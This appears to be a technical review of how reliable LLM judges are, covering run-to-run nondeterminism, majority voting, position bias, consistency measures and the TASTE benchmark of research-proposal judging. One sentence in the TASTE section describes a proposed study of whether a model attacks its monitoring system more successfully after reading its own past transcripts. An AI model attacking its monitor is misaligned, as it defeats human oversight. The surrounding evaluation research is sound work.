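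A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The programs on its chips split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

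Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fixed order, which may be one reason providers don't use it by default.

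This experiment strongly supports the explanation for open models. The explanation probably applies to commercial judges too, but outsiders can't check because they can't control the batch size on a provider's servers. Setting a random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed controls only the random draw of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Rounding should matter most on close pairs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none near 0 or 1. A judge that answers with a single letter should therefore flip only when A and B are nearly tied. A judge that reasons first has many more chances to diverge, since a near-tie between tokens at any step could change the reasoning that follows.

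### What commercial interfaces allow

Like GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol has no temperature setting. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting and any request for token probabilities when using either model. Developers can still use both features with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off. That may make the judge less accurate, so it is worth testing with reasoning on and off.

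AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts on Amazon's cloud service. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to Claude 5 Sonnet that set a temperature still succeed, but the setting has no effect. A researcher could therefore report results "at temperature zero" in good faith when the setting did nothing.

Token probabilities could replace repeated runs when a judge answers with one letter. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, a developer knows from a single call that about one run in five at temperature 1 would answer B. For a model that reasons first, the probability of the final letter is less useful because it doesn't account for the different reasoning that other runs might produce.

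Repeated runs also can't guarantee that a result will hold later, because the provider may change the model. OpenAI offers dated versions of many older models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that developers can keep using the same version. But the only version on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, gpt-6-astra, has no date. OpenAI may never change the model behind that name, but users couldn't tell from the name if it did. A name can also point to another model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol.

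It helps to save the model name returned with every response, as *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) did in a study of LLM judges on shared servers. To catch changes that leave the name the same, a developer can periodically rejudge a fixed set of pairs, in the same order and with at least two runs per session. The subtraction that isolates order effects works here too. Disagreement between the old and new sessions, minus the average repeat disagreement within them, equals the average squared change in the judge's probabilities. A result well above zero means something other than run-to-run noise has changed.

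### Voting compared with turning off randomness

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority voting over three runs with turning off random sampling as ways to deal with noise. They used the same three open models as in their MT-Bench test, but had them decide whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article.

They measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so it has the same scale as kappa. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for good agreement. The accuracy figures below are for summaries and weight consistent and inconsistent summaries equally.

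| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

All three judges were less reliable on MT-Bench than on summaries. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had MT-Bench results that imply a repeat disagreement of at least 0.26, higher than that of any commercial judge in the earlier table based on Shi and colleagues' results.

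Voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the losses were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs. It's safer to conclude that turning off sampling makes a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate.

Voting may do better because a model run without sampling takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to its most likely verdict. One early word can commit it to a line of reasoning that most sampled runs don't follow.

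### How many runs a majority needs

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each run independently gives the judge's favored verdict with probability p. A majority of three runs recovers that verdict if all three runs give it or exactly two do:

P(majority of three) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| p | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Eleven runs |
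|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.97% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At p = 0.5 the model favors neither verdict, so more runs don't help. Just above 0.5 they help very slowly. It takes about 65 runs at p = 0.6, and about 270 at p = 0.55, for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the favored verdict. For pairs this close, it makes more sense to report the split or call the pair a tie than to pay for hundreds of runs.

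In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. If that rate had held for every pair, a majority vote over three runs would have been enough to reach 95%. It took 11 runs because the judges' choices on some pairs were close to random. For pairs with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

Running every pair 11 times is therefore wasteful. At the 2.8 cents per comparison calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, judging 1,000 pairs 11 times in each order would cost about $616, compared with $56 for one run in each order. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs on every pair, followed by 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. Even five runs may be unnecessary for many pairs, because three recovered the majority verdict 95% of the time on pairs with flip rates below 10%.

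All of these percentages measure how well a vote recovers the judge's own usual verdict. Yagubyan had no human labels, so the paper counts an outcome as "incorrect" when it differs from the judge's majority verdict. On a pair where the judge usually prefers the response people rejected, voting makes the judge wrong more often. If a single run is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right only 22%.

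### Voting in both orders

Voting in a single order doesn't remove position bias, and can make the verdict depend even more on the order. Here are two invented judges, with *a* and *b* as before:

| *a* | *b* | Swap disagreement, one run in each order | Swap disagreement, majority of five in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

With *b* = 0.6, the judge favors the same response in both orders, and voting makes that preference clearer. With *b* = 0.2, it favors whichever response comes first, so a developer who ran only one order would see five nearly unanimous votes and have no reason to doubt them.

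The developer should therefore collect half the votes in each order and take a separate majority for each. If the two majorities agree, the developer can accept the verdict. If they disagree, order probably decided it, and the developer should count the pair as a tie or send it to a person. Pooling all the votes would hide the reason for an even split, because a judge that picks by position and one that picks at random both end up near 50%.

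### When every judge agrees and is wrong

Voting across several models can correct errors that only one of them makes, but it isn't always better than using a single good judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five commercial judges compared responses from nine systems. The researchers then correlated each judge's ranking of the systems with the human ranking, where 1 means an exact match. The majority vote scored 0.778, while the two best single judges each scored 0.889.

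Ba and colleagues tried to identify, without human labels, which of a panel's verdicts are unreliable. Five open models, run at temperature zero, judged every pair of responses in two benchmarks, LLMBar and LLMEval². Each model judged each pair under six conditions, seeing the responses in both orders under three sets of instructions. The standard instructions asked for the better response, the strict ones said that a response with any material error should lose, and the evidence-first ones told the judge to check facts and compliance before choosing.

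Instead of repeating prompts, they read off the probability that each judge gave to A and B. They then fitted a model to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one response divided by that of the other:

log-odds = (judge's responsiveness × pair's margin) + judge's lean + shift for the condition + judge's own extra shift + residual

A pair's margin is how strongly the panel as a whole prefers one response. To check a judge, the researchers estimated this margin from the other judges only, then used it to predict that judge's answer. A pair gets a high risk score if the predicted preference is close to even, if the judges' actual probabilities are uncertain or far from the predictions, or if the model predicts that changing the conditions would move the verdict a lot.

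The table shows how often the majority vote was wrong on all test pairs and on the half with the lowest risk scores. The last column gives the best result from four simpler scores, such as how evenly the judges' votes were split. The Chatbot Arena data came from 17 models that judged each pair in both orders under one set of instructions.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Safest half, new score | Safest half, best simpler score |
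|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The improvement over simpler scores is modest, and only the Chatbot Arena figure is based on a large test set (3,465 pairs, compared with 83 for LLMBar and 40 for LLMEval²). But the score can flag errors that a vote count would miss. On one Chatbot Arena pair, all 17 models chose the response that the human had rejected. The risk score was still 0.967 out of 1, mainly because the verdict's predicted sensitivity to the order of the responses was very high.

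The score might improve if the model treated response order more realistically. The model assumes that swapping the two responses shifts a given judge by the same amount, in the same direction, on every pair. Most of Wei and colleagues' judges leaned toward the first response on some pairs and the second on others, and the model would treat much of that variation as residual noise.

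## Twenty-one judges in 2026: stable verdicts that still depend on order

If consistent judges were usually accurate, developers could choose a judge without collecting human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that consistency can stand in for those labels, while Norman and colleagues found that very stable judges can have a strong position bias. These conclusions seem to conflict because the studies use different definitions of consistency. Norman and colleagues' stable judges gave the same verdict when the same prompt was repeated. The other paper's test mostly measures whether a verdict holds when the responses swap places, and this kind of consistency is a much better guide to accuracy.

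### The judges and the benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 from RewardBench (each pairing a chosen response with a rejected one) and 350 from JudgeBench. *JudgeBench* (2024) labels which response is objectively correct, because crowdsourced preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions.

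The researchers also tested seventeen of the judges for consistency on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with three to five runs per pair, in both orders, at temperature zero and without caching answers. To keep the judges comparable, they suppressed the reasoning that some models normally do before answering, but they could not do this evenly. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a budget of 128 reasoning tokens.

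Test-retest reliability here is Krippendorff's alpha across the repeated runs.

| Judge | MT-Bench test-retest | MT-Bench swap disagreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench test-retest | JudgeBench swap disagreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.489 | 0.974 | 0.022 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.511 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.114 | 0.457 | 0.933 | 0.105 | 0.606 |
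| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.437 | 0.915 | 0.219 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.127 | 0.396 | 0.896 | 0.380 | 0.325 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.406 | 0.979 | 0.367 | 0.289 |

MT-Bench barely separates these judges. All 21 had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

The newest judge in the study came out in March 2026, so the results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. They also don't show how any of the tested models would judge with full reasoning switched on.

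### Stable and biased at once

A judge that always picks by position is perfectly stable on repeated prompts, and Qwen 3 8B was partly like this. To see how much of its swap disagreement came from order, we can rearrange the definition of Krippendorff's alpha to get repeat disagreement:

repeat disagreement = (1 − alpha) × disagreement expected by chance

With two possible verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance is at most 0.5. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B's repeat disagreement was therefore at most 0.021 × 0.5, or about 0.01. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

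| Judge, on JudgeBench | Swap disagreement | Repeat disagreement, at most | Difference, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.011 | 0.356 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.380 | 0.052 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.219 | 0.043 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.105 | 0.034 | 0.071 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The difference is the average squared order effect. For Qwen 3 8B, random flips explain almost none of the swap disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had little swap disagreement, and random flips could explain about half of it.

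This assumes that the repeated runs behind each alpha used the same response order. They almost certainly did, because if half of Qwen 3 8B's runs had used the reverse order, its alpha on JudgeBench would have been about 0.6.

### The proposed protocol

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the headline figure.
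2. Judge every pair in both orders and report position bias, defined as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the first response.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labeled for preference and one for correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

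These are good habits, but the protocol relies on average position bias, in which order effects that run in opposite directions cancel out. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed 18.1% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.013 and changed 13.7%.

GPT-4o-mini would pass the fifth check even though its verdicts can depend on order. On MT-Bench it had a test-retest reliability of 0.959 and a position bias of 0.047, but on JudgeBench, swapping the responses changed its verdict on 38% of pairs. Reporting swap disagreement as well would reveal this and require no extra judgments, because the second check already requires both orders.

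The third check needs updating for models that no longer accept a temperature of zero. Developers can instead repeat the prompt at the settings they will use for real work.

Developers should also measure order effects on their own kind of data. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily toward the second response on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* but had a fairly small position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench.

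### The case for consistency without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, introduces Sage, which tests judges without human labels on 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. Six models of varying ability wrote the answers for the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard version. A full run costs less than $7 with a cheap commercial model. The researchers estimate that paying people for the same judgments would cost about $82,000.

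Sage produces two scores. Intra-pair instability measures how often a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap positions, with ties allowed. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all 30 to fit a single ranking of the six answers. For example, no ranking fits the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers tested 13 judges and compared their scores with their error rates on two labeled benchmarks. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means they are identical.

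| Error rate on | Correlation with intra-pair instability | Correlation with order violation |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| RewardBench 2, 599 questions | 0.890 | 0.879 |

The LLMBar result is more impressive because LLMBar's questions differ from Sage's. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, one answer is correct and the other only looks appealing, so a judge has to do more than choose the better-written answer.

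A logical argument also supports Sage. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, correcting all of a judge's errors would turn its verdicts into a ranking, so the judge must have made at least as many errors as its order violation. But this is only a minimum. A script that always prefers the longer answer has an order violation of zero and can still be wrong on a large share of pairs.

The second score also adds little to the first. Whenever a judge contradicts itself after a swap, at least one of the two verdicts has to change, so the order violation must be at least the intra-pair instability times 15, the number of pairs per question. On the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an instability of 0.072, which implies a minimum order violation of 1.08. The actual figure was 1.091. Across all 13 judges and both versions, swap disagreement accounts for 89% to 99% of the order violation, and circular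 preferences account for the rest. Brocai and Becker similarly found that, with school texts and student essays, circular preferences mostly reflected the same indecision as order effects.

Sage runs each order once, so the inconsistency it measures includes some random flips. In a separate test of 800 pairs with 20 runs each, the researchers estimated that a verdict differs from the judge's most common one at most 3% of the time, which means two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time. Even the lowest instability on the hard version, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 25%, so most of the inconsistency probably comes from order.

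The researchers also use Sage to question the reliability of human labels. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and their instability was 0.145 on the easy version and 0.332 on the hard one, compared with 0.072 and 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while Gemini's figures reflect only its own inconsistency. The human figures still support the weaker claim that one person's label is a noisy standard for close pairs.

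### Which kind of consistency predicts accuracy

The study by Norman and colleagues provides a good test of Sage's claim because it measured both kinds of consistency and agreement with labels. These are Spearman correlations with kappa, calculated from the published figures for the 17 judges that took the consistency test:

| Benchmark | Swap consistency and kappa | Test-retest reliability and kappa |
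|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| JudgeBench, leaving out Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Swap consistency correlated strongly with kappa on both benchmarks. Test-retest reliability correlated much more weakly, though its low correlation on JudgeBench is largely due to one judge.

Part of the link between swap consistency and accuracy is arithmetic, since a judge with two options is wrong in one order whenever its preference changes after a swap:

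error rate = share wrong in both orders + swap disagreement / 2

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 32.4% of items and GPT-5.4 on 18.8%. Half of the swap disagreement is 19.0 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 for GPT-5.4. Subtracting these from the error rates leaves about 13% of items that each model got wrong in both orders. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 was more accurate almost entirely because order affected it less. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from separate runs.

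But arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Across the 17 judges, the estimated share of items that a judge got wrong in both orders also correlated with swap disagreement, at about 0.65. Better models seem to have lower rates of both.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar and found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and swap disagreement. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests models that judge speech recordings, found the same ranking of models by accuracy as by swap consistency.

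Brocai and Becker are the main exception. They found a correlation of only 0.56 over all pairs between a judge's swap consistency and how well it reproduced the human ranking, which could be chance because they had just 12 combinations of judge and text collection. They were also ranking many texts, where inconsistency on close pairs matters less.

Yang and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent across runs but inaccurate. When they sampled Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same LLMBar pairs, its errors were almost perfectly correlated between runs. A single run was right on 46.3% of pairs and a majority vote of five runs on 48.2%, both below the 50% expected by chance.

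*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score each of 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave the same score all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people.

### A ranking, but not an accuracy

Swap consistency can help a developer shortlist judges, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a swap disagreement of 0.038 on MT-Bench and 0.022 on JudgeBench, but its kappa, which measures agreement with the labels, was much lower on MT-Bench (0.489) than on JudgeBench (0.875).

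It can also misrank two judges. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 changed fewer verdicts after a swap than MiniMax M2.7 (10.5% against 15.6%), but MiniMax M2.7 had the higher kappa (0.715 against 0.606).

Consistency may also depend on what the judge is comparing. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* averaged 31.4% swap disagreement on responses that contained advertising, and the best had 24.4%. On MT-Bench, the 17 judges averaged 9.9%. The models and tasks both differ, so we can't attribute the gap to either one.

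The swap disagreement expected by chance also depends on how many answers are allowed. A judge that picked A, B or tie at random with equal probability would have a swap disagreement of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for one choosing only between A and B. *mimeo* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5 among its judges, warns against comparing swap consistency with 50% for this reason.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of a reliability score that mostly describes the items. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Its marks scored 0.522 on a standard measure of internal consistency, which needs no labels. The error-free labels scored 0.523, so a perfect judge would have done almost the same. In simulations with a fixed error rate, Zhu could move the measure from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the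 answers varied in quality. Sage partly avoids this problem by giving every judge the same items, which makes comparisons between judges fairer.

Most of the evidence for Sage's claim also comes from benchmarks where one answer is objectively better. MT-Bench is the main test here that used human preferences, and its kappas were so close together that even a correlation of 0.83 reflects differences between judges that were nearly equally good.

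### A gap that chance agreement does not explain

Norman and colleagues stress that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, which they put at about 1/3 because there are three possible labels. But with that value, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77. If both published figures covered the same items, chance agreement would have to be much higher:

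p_e = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

With two labels, this would require the people and the judge to favor the same letter, each choosing it about 81% of the time. The paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced, so that can't be the reason.

The likely reason is human ties, which the paper excludes from raw agreement but may include in kappa. The paper doesn't mention excluding them when it defines kappa, and its appendix lists the MT-Bench format as A, B or tie.

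We can test this explanation on Qwen 3 8B, which had a raw agreement of 0.810. Suppose people called a tie on 21% of comparisons, the rate estimated earlier from the 2023 votes. Suppose also that the judge never did, and chose A and B equally often. Then:

observed agreement = 0.810 × 0.79 = 0.640

chance agreement = 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.395

kappa = (0.640 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.405

The published kappa is 0.406. Under the same assumptions, Krippendorff's alpha, which calculates chance agreement from the two raters' average label rates, should be 0.388. The published alpha is 0.387. Such a close match is partly luck, but it is hard to explain if kappa excluded ties.

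For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.46, somewhat below the published 0.511. The model would score higher than predicted if it called some ties correctly.

Without ties, a raw agreement of 0.849 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. Correcting for chance therefore accounts for about 15 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34-point gap, and the other 19 probably come from including ties. Both published figures can be right because they measure different things.

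A smaller mismatch on JudgeBench is harder to explain. JudgeBench's labels record which of two responses is correct, so there should be no human ties to leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the published kappa is 0.841. The numbers would fit if about 5% of its replies had no clear verdict and were left out of raw agreement but counted as wrong in kappa. The paper doesn't explain how it scored such replies.

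### A position bias above its maximum

The position bias figures have a different problem. Let *f* be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first response both times, and *s* the share on which it picks the second both times. On every other pair, it picks the first response in exactly one of the two orders. So, if it can't declare a tie:

P(first wins) = *f* + (1 − *f* − *s*)/2 = 0.5 + (*f* − *s*)/2

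The distance from 0.5 is at most (*f* + *s*)/2, which is half the swap disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a swap disagreement of 0.122 on MT-Bench, so its position bias could not exceed 0.061, but the published figure is 0.125. Nine of the 17 judges exceed their limits. The appendix defines position bias the same way as the main text.

One explanation is that the researchers calculated the share of first-position wins minus the share of second-position wins, which is twice the measure they define. The limit would then be the full swap disagreement. Thirteen of the 17 judges would stay within it, and the other four would exceed it by at most 0.006. The position bias figures came from separate runs, which could easily produce differences that small.

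Ties are another possible explanation. A judge that ignores order but calls a tie on 10% of pairs would pick the first response 45% of the time, which would look like a position bias of 0.05. But Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to call ties on at least 13% of pairs, and Qwen 3 8B on about 20%. Their kappa and alpha figures suggest that both rarely called ties, so the missing factor of two is the more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would settle the question.

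If the factor of two explains the discrepancy, the position bias under the written definition was about 0.096 for Qwen 3 8B, not 0.192, and about 0.063 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both values would fall below the protocol's threshold of 0.10, so the fifth check would flag neither of the two judges that the study presents as stable but biased. Their swap disagreement would be unaffected. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the responses swapped places, compared with less than 1% when the order stayed the same.

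## When experts disagree: judging research proposals in TASTE

A judge's accuracy means little if the human labels behind it are unreliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a question on which even specialists disagree. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. A judge could in principle match the labels more often than a second researcher does, so 77% isn't a ceiling.

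### How ten researchers produced the labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers never thought of. One proposal for that question would test whether a model attacks its monitoring system more successfully after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them working on each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

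Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. TASTE therefore uses only pairs where one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Each label is that one researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another 27.

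To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they took one person's score for each and treated the higher-scored proposal as the preferred one. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, excluding ties. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

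Only the researchers had a discussion, so the comparison with models is not quite like for like. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its authors agreed that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

### How the models judged

Baig and colleagues prompted each model to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The prompt included the researchers' own instructions and requested a paragraph of reasoning followed by a probability. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the research questions. Baig and colleagues averaged the four probabilities and took the proposal above 50% as the verdict. This gives one verdict per pair, and the averaging cancels any lean toward the first position, so the measure differs from both Acc_both and Acc_random.

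Swapping the order of the proposals changed Fable 5's probability by an average of 4 percentage points, the same as rerunning the identical prompt. For Qwen3.7-Max, the average change was 25 points after a swap and 16 after a rerun, so order probably mattered. Subtracting the rerun average from the swap average, as before, would not isolate the order effect here, because these are averages of absolute changes rather than squared ones.

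### Ninety-two pairs

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a coin-tossing judge on TASTE:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

A 95% interval therefore extends about ten points on either side of the score. Fable 5's 60% is 1.9 standard errors above chance, but it is the highest of 19 scores. If 19 judges tossed coins independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average and the lowest about 40%. The actual scores ran from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, which is almost exactly what coin tosses would produce.

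The ranking of models on TASTE is therefore nearly worthless. It also changed when Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own preference instead of a prediction. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

The true uncertainty is larger still, because the pairs are not independent. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of these appear in ten pairs each. A judge that misjudges one of the four could get all ten of its pairs wrong. In the extreme case, a judge guessing at random would get either all ten pairs right or all ten wrong for each of the four proposals, and the standard error would be about 12 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs without those four proposals.

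Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 does better than chance. It scored 62% on those 52 pairs, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

### Scores below 50%

Seven of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored below 50%. The lowest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 41%.

Flipping noise alone can't explain an expected accuracy below 50%, because in the noise model it moves a judge's accuracy toward 50% but never past it.

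This holds only if right and wrong verdicts flip equally often. If a judge with a noise-free accuracy of 0.55 flips 20% of its right verdicts and 5% of its wrong ones, its average accuracy falls to 0.46. A single test can also score below 50% by chance. On 92 independent pairs, a judge that guessed at random would score 39% or lower about once in 40 tests. The remaining explanation is that the judge systematically prefers what people rejected.

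The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to reward a proposal for how closely it answered the question. The models still seem to have done so on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. With the question visible, they averaged 33% on these pairs, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Fable 5 scored 31%, compared with 69% on pairs from different questions.

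Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and the models probably shared many of their errors. But hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points for five of the leading models, which supports the explanation.

### What a perfect judge would score

Even a perfect judge would lose points when a label is wrong. Suppose every pair has a consensus answer, meaning the one most qualified people would choose, and each person matches it with probability h, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both match the consensus or both miss it:

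agreement = h² + (1 − h)²

Solving for h gives:

h = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench votes when ties were left out. That implies one person's label matches the consensus with probability h = (1 + √0.62)/2, or about 0.89, so a judge that always matched the consensus would match one person's label only about 89% of the time. On TASTE, 77% agreement implies that such a judge would score about 87%.

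A judge can thus agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models that did this after training on scientists' preferences between research ideas. In biology, the trained model was right on 62% to 69% of pairs, depending on whether the scientists were rating novelty, feasibility or probability.

Label errors affect a judge's score in the same way as flipping noise, with 1 − h in place of q. If Fable 5's errors are unrelated to the label errors, its 60% score on TASTE corresponds to about 64% agreement with the consensus, since (0.60 − 0.13)/0.74 ≈ 0.64. Noisy labels therefore explain little of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

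The 87% estimate holds only if the labels and the scores used to check them are equally reliable. The labels are probably more reliable, because only they required strong confidence. If the checking scores matched the consensus 80% of the time, the labels would have to match it about 96% of the time for the two to agree 77% of the time.

### Do people make independent errors?

TASTE allows a rough test of the independence assumption. Two researchers other than the labeler both reject a label if it is right and they are both wrong, or if it is wrong and they are both right. If each researcher is independently right with probability h, the probability of a joint rejection is h(1 − h)² + (1 − h)h², which simplifies to h(1 − h). The probability that they split, with one rejecting the label and the other accepting it, is 2h(1 − h), so splits should be twice as common as joint rejections.

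Baig and colleagues found the reverse, with the other researchers' scores mostly going against the label on 16 pairs and splitting evenly on only 6. Ties explain part of this, because when one researcher scores two proposals equally, the other decides the result. A tie rate of 28% would be consistent with the seven pairs that had no usable comparison, and would lower the expected ratio of splits to rejections from 2 to about 0.8, still above the observed ratio of about 0.4. The two researchers had also discussed the proposals with each other, which would make them more likely to agree. It seems doubtful that their judgments were independent, but 22 pairs are too few to be sure.

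Another problem is that h varies between pairs. Suppose people all agree on 62% of pairs and choose at random on the other 38%. Two people still agree 81% of the time, but no judge can expect to match more than 81% of one person's labels, because the random choices follow no consensus. If h is never below 0.5, the best possible score lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula.

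### Human agreement on summaries and chat

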